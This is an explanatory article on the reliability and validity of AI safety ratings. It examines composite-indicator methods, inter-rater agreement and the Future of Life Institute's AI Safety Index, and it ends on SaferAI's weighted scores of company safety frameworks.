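# How far AI safety ratings, company scorecards and composite benchmarks can be trusted

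## What AI safety ratings measure and how their quality is tested

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that sums up how an AI company, or one of its models, performs on safety. Non-profits, academics and private individuals produce them. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes letter grades from a panel of experts. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores companies' published safety policies. Academic groups score models on standard tests. Indexes that rank models by general capability are similar, because they also combine many results into one number.

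A rater is the person, panel, organisation or model that assigns the scores. An indicator is one item on which the rater scores a company or model, such as whether the company has a whistleblowing policy. A rubric is the set of written rules for what earns which score. A composite is a single number that combines several indicators.

### Documents, conduct and model behaviour

AI safety ratings can measure quite different things. Some grade a company's documents, especially its safety framework, the published policy in which the company says how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Anyone can check these grades against the text, but a grade based only on the text doesn't show whether the company follows its policy.

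Other ratings grade a company's conduct, such as whether it tested a model before release or disclosed an incident. Outsiders cannot see much of this conduct, so raters often rely on public evidence. For example, one indicator in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concerned whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. The raters judged this from documents, checking whether the company names such a team and whether its documentation points to adequate resources or authority.

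Ratings of model behaviour start from a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The rater observes the model directly and reports, for example, how often it refuses harmful requests, but the results leave out the setting in which the model is used. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that safety emerges from interactions between systems, users and contexts, and a benchmark holds most of that fixed.

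A company could publish an excellent safety framework, ignore it, and release a model that refuses every harmful prompt in a test. Separate ratings of its documents, conduct and models would then differ even if each was accurate.

### From indicators to a published number

The rater begins by choosing indicators, which is hard because "safety" has no natural unit. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels in getting from a vague idea to a number: the background concept (everything people mean by the word), an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition (rubrics, annotators, scoring rules), and the measurements themselves. These levels help separate two kinds of criticism that are easily confused. The complaint that a company rating leaves out present-day harms such as bias is about the definition, while the complaint that two people read the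 whistleblowing rubric differently is about the instrument.

Next the rater gathers evidence and finds gaps, since companies leave many questions unanswered. The main guide to this and the later steps is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for indexes that rank countries. Data can be missing at random or because of the value they would have shown, as when rich households decline to report their income. No statistical test can show which has happened. A company that publishes nothing about its security may have poor security, or it may not want to help attackers. A rater who scores the missing indicator as zero assumes the worst, while one who leaves it out of the average assumes that the lack of disclosure is unrelated to how good the company's security is.

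With the evidence in hand, the rater applies the rubric and scores each indicator. The scores may come in different units (a yes or no, a percentage, a grade from one to five), so they need a common scale before anyone can add them up. A frequent choice is min-max normalisation:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Min-max scaling gives the worst performer 0 and the best 1. If the refusal rates of five models run from 96% to 99%, it stretches a gap of three percentage points over the whole scale, and the model at 96% looks as though it had failed.

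Then come the weights, the share that each indicator has in the composite, and the combining. By far the most widespread method, according to the OECD, is the weighted sum. For scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1,

composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

which is a weighted average. Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, with scores out of 100. Alder writes well and behaves less well; Birch is the other way round.

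| | Documents | Conduct | Model behaviour | Total with weights 50/25/25 | Total with weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 58 |
| Birch | 50 | 75 | 70 | 61.25 | 68 |

On the same evidence, Alder scores almost nine points higher than Birch under one set of weights and ten points lower under the other. If conduct and model behaviour split the remaining weight evenly, Alder leads whenever documents count for more than 36% of the total. Equal weights put Birch slightly ahead, 65 to 63.3, but equal weighting is also a choice. Weighting each indicator equally can also weight the categories unequally. If a rater uses ten indicators for documents and five for conduct, documents make up two thirds of the total.

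A weighted average also lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. The OECD illustrates this with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6. A geometric average, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. A rater who uses a weighted average for AI companies accepts that a good whistleblowing policy can make up for a failure to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, to a degree set by the weights.

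Finally, the rater publishes the result as a table, a rank or a letter grade. The OECD observes that the public and policymakers generally do not read the notes on method, so most users base their whole understanding on the summary.

### Reliability, validity, reproducibility and legitimacy

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a rating, with the same or another rater, gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the rating measures what it is named for. Suppose someone rates companies' commitment to safety by counting the pages of their safety frameworks. Any two people will get the same count, this month and next, so the rating is almost perfectly reliable, but it has almost no validity as a measure of commitment.

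A refusal rate can be highly repeatable and still be only a proxy for safety. Yu and colleagues object that benchmark developers treat such proxies as if they were real-world outcomes, even though halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

A panel might ask the right question ("would this company stop if its model proved dangerous?") and still give widely different scores. People can't learn much about a company from a score that depends mostly on who gave it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety-benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and one called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". Some of the others disagreed with the spirit of this, saying that people differ about what is safe. On that view, low agreement is information about the subject rather than a defect in the measurement.

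*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on model judges (language models that score the answers of other models), lists several kinds of evidence for validity that also apply directly to company ratings. Content validity means that the indicators cover all relevant aspects of what is being rated. Convergent validity means that the rating correlates with other measurements of the same thing, and predictive validity means that it forecasts something observable, such as later incidents. Predictive evidence would be the most persuasive for company ratings, but it is also the hardest to get because the catastrophes that safety frameworks address have so far not happened.

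A rating is reproducible if an outsider can redo it from the published evidence, rubric and weights and get the same result. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, tested this for threat severity ratings originally made by one rater. Eight independent participants filled in the same 21 rubric items for each threat, without calculating the final score or picking a severity band. Their answers reproduced the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. In a weaker sense, a rating is reproducible if the rater publishes every score and weight so that anyone can recompute the total, even if nobody else would have given those scores.

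A rating has legitimacy when the companies it judges and the people who use it accept the rater's right to judge. No statistic measures this. The OECD says a composite is justified by its fitness for purpose and by "peer acceptance", and it expects weights drawn from expert opinion to add legitimacy. It also notes that users may trust data because of their image of the producer. A page count published by a respected public agency could therefore have legitimacy without validity, and a careful, accurate rating might fail to persuade anyone because a competitor paid the analyst.

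### Agreement between raters, and agreement by chance

The simplest test of reliability is to have two raters score the same items independently and calculate their agreement rate, which is the share of items they scored the same. However, the rate can be high by chance alone. If two people each answer "yes" to 90% of the questions, picked at random, they will both say yes 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for an agreement rate of 82%.

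Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two pairs of raters who each agree on 84 of 100 yes-or-no items can have very different kappas. If each rater in the first pair says yes 90 times, the agreement expected by chance is 82% and kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If each rater in the second pair says yes 50 times, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.34/0.50, or 0.68.

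Commercial raters can agree on most items and still have low agreement after correcting for chance. Brand-safety services tell advertisers which news articles they should avoid appearing beside. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that two of them, Oracle and IAS, gave the same verdict on about 70% of 329 articles. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.42, well under the 0.67 that researchers commonly require even for tentative conclusions. IAS and another service, DV, agreed on 63% of 94 articles, with an alpha of only 0.19.

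Critics of kappa point out that it can be very low despite high agreement when nearly every item deserves the same answer, and that the usual labels for its values (such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80) began as two statisticians' personal opinion. The agreement rate, kappa and the spread of the scores are best read together.

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 AI-written replies to mental-health prompts. The intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the criterion, which is below a common minimum of 0.40 and means that most of the variation came from something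 other than the replies. Averaging over more raters reduces random error, but these psychiatrists differed consistently, and in interviews each explained a coherent clinical philosophy behind their scores. The average of their scores may therefore reflect a view that none of them holds.

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation can be low even when raters mostly agree, if most items get the same score. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two AI models scored the same discussion messages. On some criteria their scores matched exactly for most messages, but the correlation was low because the scores varied so little.

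How well raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Four raters coded a set of research papers for *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 when identifying the metric a paper used, which the paper states, but 0.54 when judging whether the paper used the metric properly. Company ratings include both kinds of question. Raters would probably agree much more on whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy than on whether the policy is adequate.

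### The OECD and European Commission checks

The handbook gives ten steps for building a composite, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. The Joint Research Centre has since built many of the handbook's recommendations into software called the COIN Tool. Three of the handbook's checks matter most for AI safety ratings.

One requirement is a stated theory of what is being measured. The builder should define this first and then choose indicators that fit the definition, rather than start from whatever data are available. Starting from the data is very tempting where companies control most of the evidence.

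Another is openness about weights. The OECD treats all weights as value judgements, whichever method produces them, and says a composite can still be valid without an objective way to set them, as long as the whole process is transparent.

Another test is sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a ranking holds when the debatable choices behind it are changed. The OECD applies it to a United Nations index of technological achievement, using eight indicators for 23 countries. Under five weighting methods, Finland always came first (once in a tie), while Norway ranged from 5th to 16th. The OECD then varied several choices at once, including the normalisation, the weights, the method of combining indicators and which indicator to leave out. On average, a country moved almost three places from its original rank. The method of combining indicators mattered most, and countries in the middle of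 the table moved more than those at either end.

More recent composites show a similar pattern. Changing the weights or averaging method of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries and was checked with the COIN Tool, mainly affects the middle ranks. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2027), a panel at a global bank scored ten AI platforms on nine capabilities. Reweighting the totals to favour governance or developers' needs changed the order of some adjacent platforms but moved none out of its tier. The paper's conclusion, "Tiers, not ranks", is a sensible default for reading any close ranking.

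A ranking can pass this test and still have a validity problem. Ali and colleagues found that scores for eight of the nine capabilities tracked the total almost perfectly, although capabilities such as memory and support for open protocols have little to do with each other. They suspect a halo effect, in which a good demonstration lifts every score, and estimate that the panel had measured about one and a half things instead of nine. Reweighting can't change a ranking much when its component scores rise and fall together. They also could not check whether the panel's members had agreed with each other, because the bank had not kept the individual scores.

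Together with the tests of agreement and the matter of acceptance, the checks give a set of questions to put to any AI safety rating:

- What does the rater mean by safety, and do the indicators cover it?
- What evidence does the rater use, and what happens to a company's score when the company stays silent?
- Did more than one rater score each item independently, and how far did they agree beyond chance?
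- Does the rater publish the rubric, scores and weights, so that an outsider can redo the sum?
- Does the order survive other reasonable weights, another way of combining, or the loss of one indicator?
- Does the rating match anything outside itself, such as another rating or later events?
- Who accepts the rater's judgement, and why?

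## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: grades from an expert panel

The AI Safety Index gives each of the leading AI companies a letter grade for safety. A panel of outside experts awards the grades based on the companies' documents, their conduct and the behaviour of their models. As of early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute has published four editions, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest is *AI Safety Index* (2026), known as the Summer 2026 edition.

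### From evidence to grade

The institute chooses companies with the most capable models, judging partly by the public leaderboard Arena, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and the French company Mistral, which is new to the Index.

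There are 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release, rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, the handling of serious incidents, military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, following criteria from SaferAI.
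- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on AI laws.

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: the technical reports that companies release with their models, policies, research papers, interviews and press reports. To fill gaps, the institute sent each company a 35-question survey, with many questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

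Staff then compiled the evidence into grading sheets that show what each company has done on each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant law, partly because Chinese companies are subject to binding regulations and make fewer voluntary promises than American ones. The Future of Life Institute says this legal material is context for the reviewers, not an official rubric.

Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded only domains close to their own expertise, and gave a company one letter for a whole domain instead of a score for every indicator. The sheets describe the grades in absolute terms, so all nine companies could get an A, or all nine an F. But the sheets don't set weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may base most of a company's governance grade on its treatment of whistleblowers, while another looks mainly at its legal structure.

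The institute turns the letters into numbers on the scale that American schools use for grade point averages:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

It then averages twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

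The six domains count equally, but the indicators within them have no fixed weights. If a reviewer gives every indicator in a domain the same weight, each of the four in Existential Safety contributes about 4.2% of the overall score (1/24), and each of the ten in Information Sharing contributes about 1.7% (1/60).

### The Summer 2026 scores

| Company | Score, Winter 2025 | Score, Summer 2026 | Letter in the 2026 table | Nearest letter |
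|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The "nearest letter" column is a recalculation. The letters by domain are:

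| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
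| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, and credited them mainly for research and for supporting outside researchers. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached a dangerous threshold.

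The domain letter grades don't show all the differences between companies. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+ there. Alibaba Cloud ranks one place below Z.ai, even though it has the same letter in five domains and a higher one in the sixth. Score differences within the same letter grade must explain this, but the institute publishes no domain scores for Summer 2026.

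### What rounding does

The institute treats each letter's value as a minimum, so a B- requires a score of at least 2.7. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, although it is 0.04 below the value for a B- and 0.36 above the value for a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades.

Treating a letter's value as its lower boundary is reasonable for a single exam, where the student has to earn the grade, but it gives odd results when several reviewers' grades are averaged. Suppose nine reviewers give a company a B- and a tenth gives it a C+. The average is 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the published grade is a C+, which only one reviewer chose.

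OpenAI's letter grade varies even within the Summer 2026 edition, where its score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the results table and a C+ in the paragraph above it. The C+ is probably a mistake, because the C follows the rule of rounding down. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), or Winter 2025, published both a number and a letter for each company in each domain, and all 48 letters fit that rule, including a C for Google DeepMind's 2.28 in Information Sharing.

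The rule also affects how many companies fail. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail in the published table, but only Mistral would fail with rounding to the nearest letter. The institute concludes from the three failures that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one company is American, one Chinese and one European. However, the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a coarser scale of whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

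| Scale and rule | Companies with an F |
|---|---|
| Plus and minus grades, rounded down (as published) | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Plus and minus grades, nearest | Mistral |
| Whole letters, rounded down | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Whole letters, nearest | DeepSeek, Mistral |

The companies at the bottom still did badly, since 0.47 is a poor score on any scale. The numerical scores are available, but most people will see the letter grades. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported on the Winter 2025 edition under a headline saying that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on "an existential safety index". Existential Safety was one of six domains, and all three companies got a D overall.

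### How much changed between editions

The Summer 2026 table shows a downward arrow beside OpenAI, whose grade fell from C+ to C. Its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but its grade stayed the same.

A difference of 0.03 is too small to interpret. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute required at least three reviewers per domain. If three people grade a domain and one of them raises a company from C+ to B-, the domain score rises by 0.13 (0.4/3) and the overall score by 0.02 (0.13/6). So one reviewer changing one grade by one step could account for most of a decline the size of OpenAI's.

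The panel also changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley graded in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, while Robert Trager of Oxford joined. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. OpenAI's score may have dropped slightly because the company became less safe or because the panel and indicators changed. The falls of 0.52 for xAI and 0.55 for DeepSeek are much harder to attribute to these changes.

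The Winter 2025 scores also allow a simple sensitivity analysis, which the OECD recommends. Averaging the six published domain scores reproduces all eight overall scores to within 0.01, which confirms that the domains count equally. Leaving out one domain at a time then shows how much the ranking depends on each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the first three places, in that order, every time. Meta, which ranked sixth, moved to fourth without Information Sharing and to last without Safety Frameworks. It could move this far because only 0.19 points separated the companies in fourth and eighth place.

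Nobody outside the institute can repeat this for Summer 2026, because each domain letter covers a range of scores. Anthropic's letters, for example, are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. In this respect, the newer edition is less reproducible than the older one.

### Expert discretion and the missing measure of agreement

The Future of Life Institute lets the reviewers choose the weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. The Index covers technical research, corporate governance and public policy, and the institute wants specialists to judge each. If the weights were fixed, the institute would have to decide in advance, for example, how much a reward for reporting bugs counts relative to a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm.

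Meta's governance grade shows how reviewers can use discretion to weigh a company's conduct against its written policies. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases. A formula with fixed weights would give the policy its usual credit regardless of that conduct.

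The treatment of military work is less reassuring. The new indicator on military use applies to all nine companies, and the institute describes xAI and Mistral as actively seeking defence partnerships. Yet the institute says reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". The reviewers may have had good reasons, but because they set their own weights, outsiders cannot tell whether they held Anthropic to a different standard.

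The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between this freedom and consistency across reviewers and domains, and says that panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. The size of the problem is unknown because calculating an agreement rate, Cohen's kappa or an intraclass correlation requires the individual scores, which the institute keeps confidential. Even with those scores, the data would be incomplete, because not every reviewer graded every domain and few pairs of reviewers graded all the same ones.

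We can infer a little from the averages about how individual reviewers graded. In Winter 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored exactly 0.00 for Existential Safety, so every reviewer must have given them an F. Both scored 0.55 for Safety Frameworks. No grade lies between F (0) and D- (0.7), so at least one reviewer must have given each company an F and at least one must have given it a D- or higher.

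The same reasoning works, more loosely, for Mistral in Summer 2026. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- in Information Sharing contributes less than 1, so the rest must come from the five domains in which the table shows an F. An F means a domain score below 0.7, so at least two of those five scores must be above zero, and in each of those domains at least one reviewer gave Mistral a passing grade.

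The reviewers' comments also differ, especially on missing information, which each reviewer has to decide how to treat under the Index. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, particularly academics whose students go on to work at these companies. But the institute could publish the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest in each domain, to show roughly how much the reviewers agreed without identifying anyone.

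### Public evidence and the survey

Even if the panelists agreed perfectly, their grades would be limited by the evidence they had. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this, and it warns that safety culture may get too little credit because it is hard to document. The institute also says that the Current Harms domain, which relies on benchmarks and reported incidents, probably understates the scope of harm.

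The survey collects evidence that is otherwise unavailable, but only from companies that answer it. In Summer 2026 the five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. The same was true in Winter 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered and ranked above Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Between the two editions Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh.

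Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to fill in a safety survey. Their answers may also raise their grades directly, by giving reviewers evidence to credit where they would otherwise have none. Other events may have affected the grades of Meta and xAI too. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children. The rankings alone are not enough to separate these effects, and some of the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table may reflect cooperation with the institute.

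### Independence of the institute and its reviewers

The Future of Life Institute calls the Index independent, and nothing in the published method gives the rated companies a say in their grades. But the institute is not neutral on AI policy, since in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for US federal and state AI safety rules. Its home page lists the Index alongside that campaign among recent projects.

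The people behind the Index are just as open about their views. For *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, and Sabina Nong, the researcher who led the evidence-gathering. Tegmark argued that the race between companies can only end well with "binding safety standards on everyone". Nong called corporate self-governance "just in itself inadequate". The institute that holds these views also chooses the indicators and reviewers, and prepares the sheets the reviewers work from.

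Two Information Sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's own activities. A company gets credit under one for answering the institute's survey, and under the other for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Winter 2025 edition of the index describes the statement as "issued by FLI", and added the indicator within weeks of the statement's publication. A company that considers such a ban a mistake can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

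These two indicators probably have little effect on the scores. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, and the difference between an A and an F on both would be worth 0.13 points. That could still change the order of companies with close scores. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The reviewers' weights are unknown, so nobody can say whether the two indicators decided that order.

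A third indicator, on companies' engagement with AI safety laws, also overlaps with the institute's campaigning. The case for including this one is stronger, because lobbying is conduct, and a company that publicly asks for regulation while privately opposing it misrepresents its position. But whether opposing a particular bill makes a company less safe depends on whether the bill is good, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the grade.

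The Existential Safety domain reflects the institute's priorities more than any single indicator does. The institute notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, but includes it because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. In Winter 2025, removing the domain would have raised Anthropic from C+ to B-, xAI from D to D+ and Alibaba Cloud from D- to D. Including it made the whole industry look worse but did not change the order of the eight companies.

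The institute selects reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but they can still have strong opinions. Six of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026 work at universities. The other, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley has warned about them for years. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the panel includes several researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel of people who think the dangers are exaggerated might well rank the companies similarly but give them all higher grades.

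There is a good case for an openly committed rater. Readers know where the institute stands and can allow for it. They can also check much of its evidence, because its 85 pages of grading sheets link to their sources. An organisation with no particular view about AI risk would have less reason to do this work twice a year, and people who know the subject well enough to grade it usually have opinions about it. Financial ties are a separate problem. Reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outsiders who test their models, which limits those testers' independence.

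Friendliness towards the institute has not brought companies good grades either. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, has a D-. Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and his company xAI has an F.

But readers who know which way a rater leans still don't know how far. To measure that, the institute would have to give the same sheets to a second panel with different views on AI risk and publish both sets of grades.

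### How the companies have replied

The rated companies have said little in public about the Index. After the Winter 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither reply addressed the Index's method. The other six companies did not immediately respond.

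Mistral has made the only substantive objection, after coming last in Summer 2026. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral said the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that the Index penalises this work, because the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that risk.

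The objection has some force. One indicator in Current Harms covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and a company that releases the model's weights can do little to stop them. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. But in the same edition, releasing weights counted in a company's favour under Existential Safety, as help for outside researchers, though two reviewers doubted that it should.

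Most of Mistral's low marks are unrelated to open weights. A company that releases open models can still test them for dangerous capabilities, publish a whistleblowing policy and write a safety framework. Mistral signed the 2024 Seoul AI summit commitments, which included publishing such a framework, but had not published one when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Tegmark told AFP, in the report carried by eNCA, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

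The ranking also doesn't divide neatly between companies with open models and those with closed ones. The top four are American companies with closed models, as Krishan observed, but xAI is also American and closed, and it scored below two Chinese companies that release open models. Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the leaders do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been doing this the longest.

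Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answered it, after little or no interest at first. But participation has not grown recently. Five of eight companies answered in Winter 2025, and five of nine in Summer 2026.

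## SaferAI's ratings: 65 weighted criteria applied to company safety frameworks

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI fixes every weight in advance and publishes every score with a reason. Its ratings are also much narrower, covering only each company's safety framework and none of the other evidence used in the AI Safety Index.

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second edition in July 2025. The scores below come from an update to the second edition, finished in early 2026. The update covers the 12 companies that published a safety framework as they had promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

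### From a framework's wording to a percentage

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria): how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15): how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable thresholds tell it that it needs stronger safeguards.
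- Risk treatment (21): the safeguards themselves, covering theft, misuse and loss of control, and how the company monitors them.
- Risk governance (20): who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

Each criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain. The scorer compares the framework with the checklist and picks one of seven values.

| Score | Meaning |
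|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Wording matters a great deal. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will".

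One criterion is whether the company clearly defines its risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk it will accept, in each area. Describing a scenario is enough. Meta scored 75% because it lists, for each area, the catastrophic outcomes it must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly sets no limit for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

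The criterion makes up a third of a group worth 80% of a larger group, which in turn is worth 35% of its dimension. Its share of the total is therefore

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0233, or 2.3%

so Meta's 75% adds 1.75 points to its overall score and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.23.

The same multiplication gives very unequal weights. Two criteria count for 5% each: whether the framework covers the main risks in the literature, and whether it justifies the ones it omits. A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for less than 0.2%. SaferAI set these weights by its own judgement of each criterion's importance. A reader might well think the promise deserves more, but a different weight wouldn't change the ranking, because all 12 companies scored 0% on it.

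SaferAI scores 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. For each score, it publishes the relevant quotations from the company's framework, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Together, these run to over 100,000 words.

### The results and the peer ceiling

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
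| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
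| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
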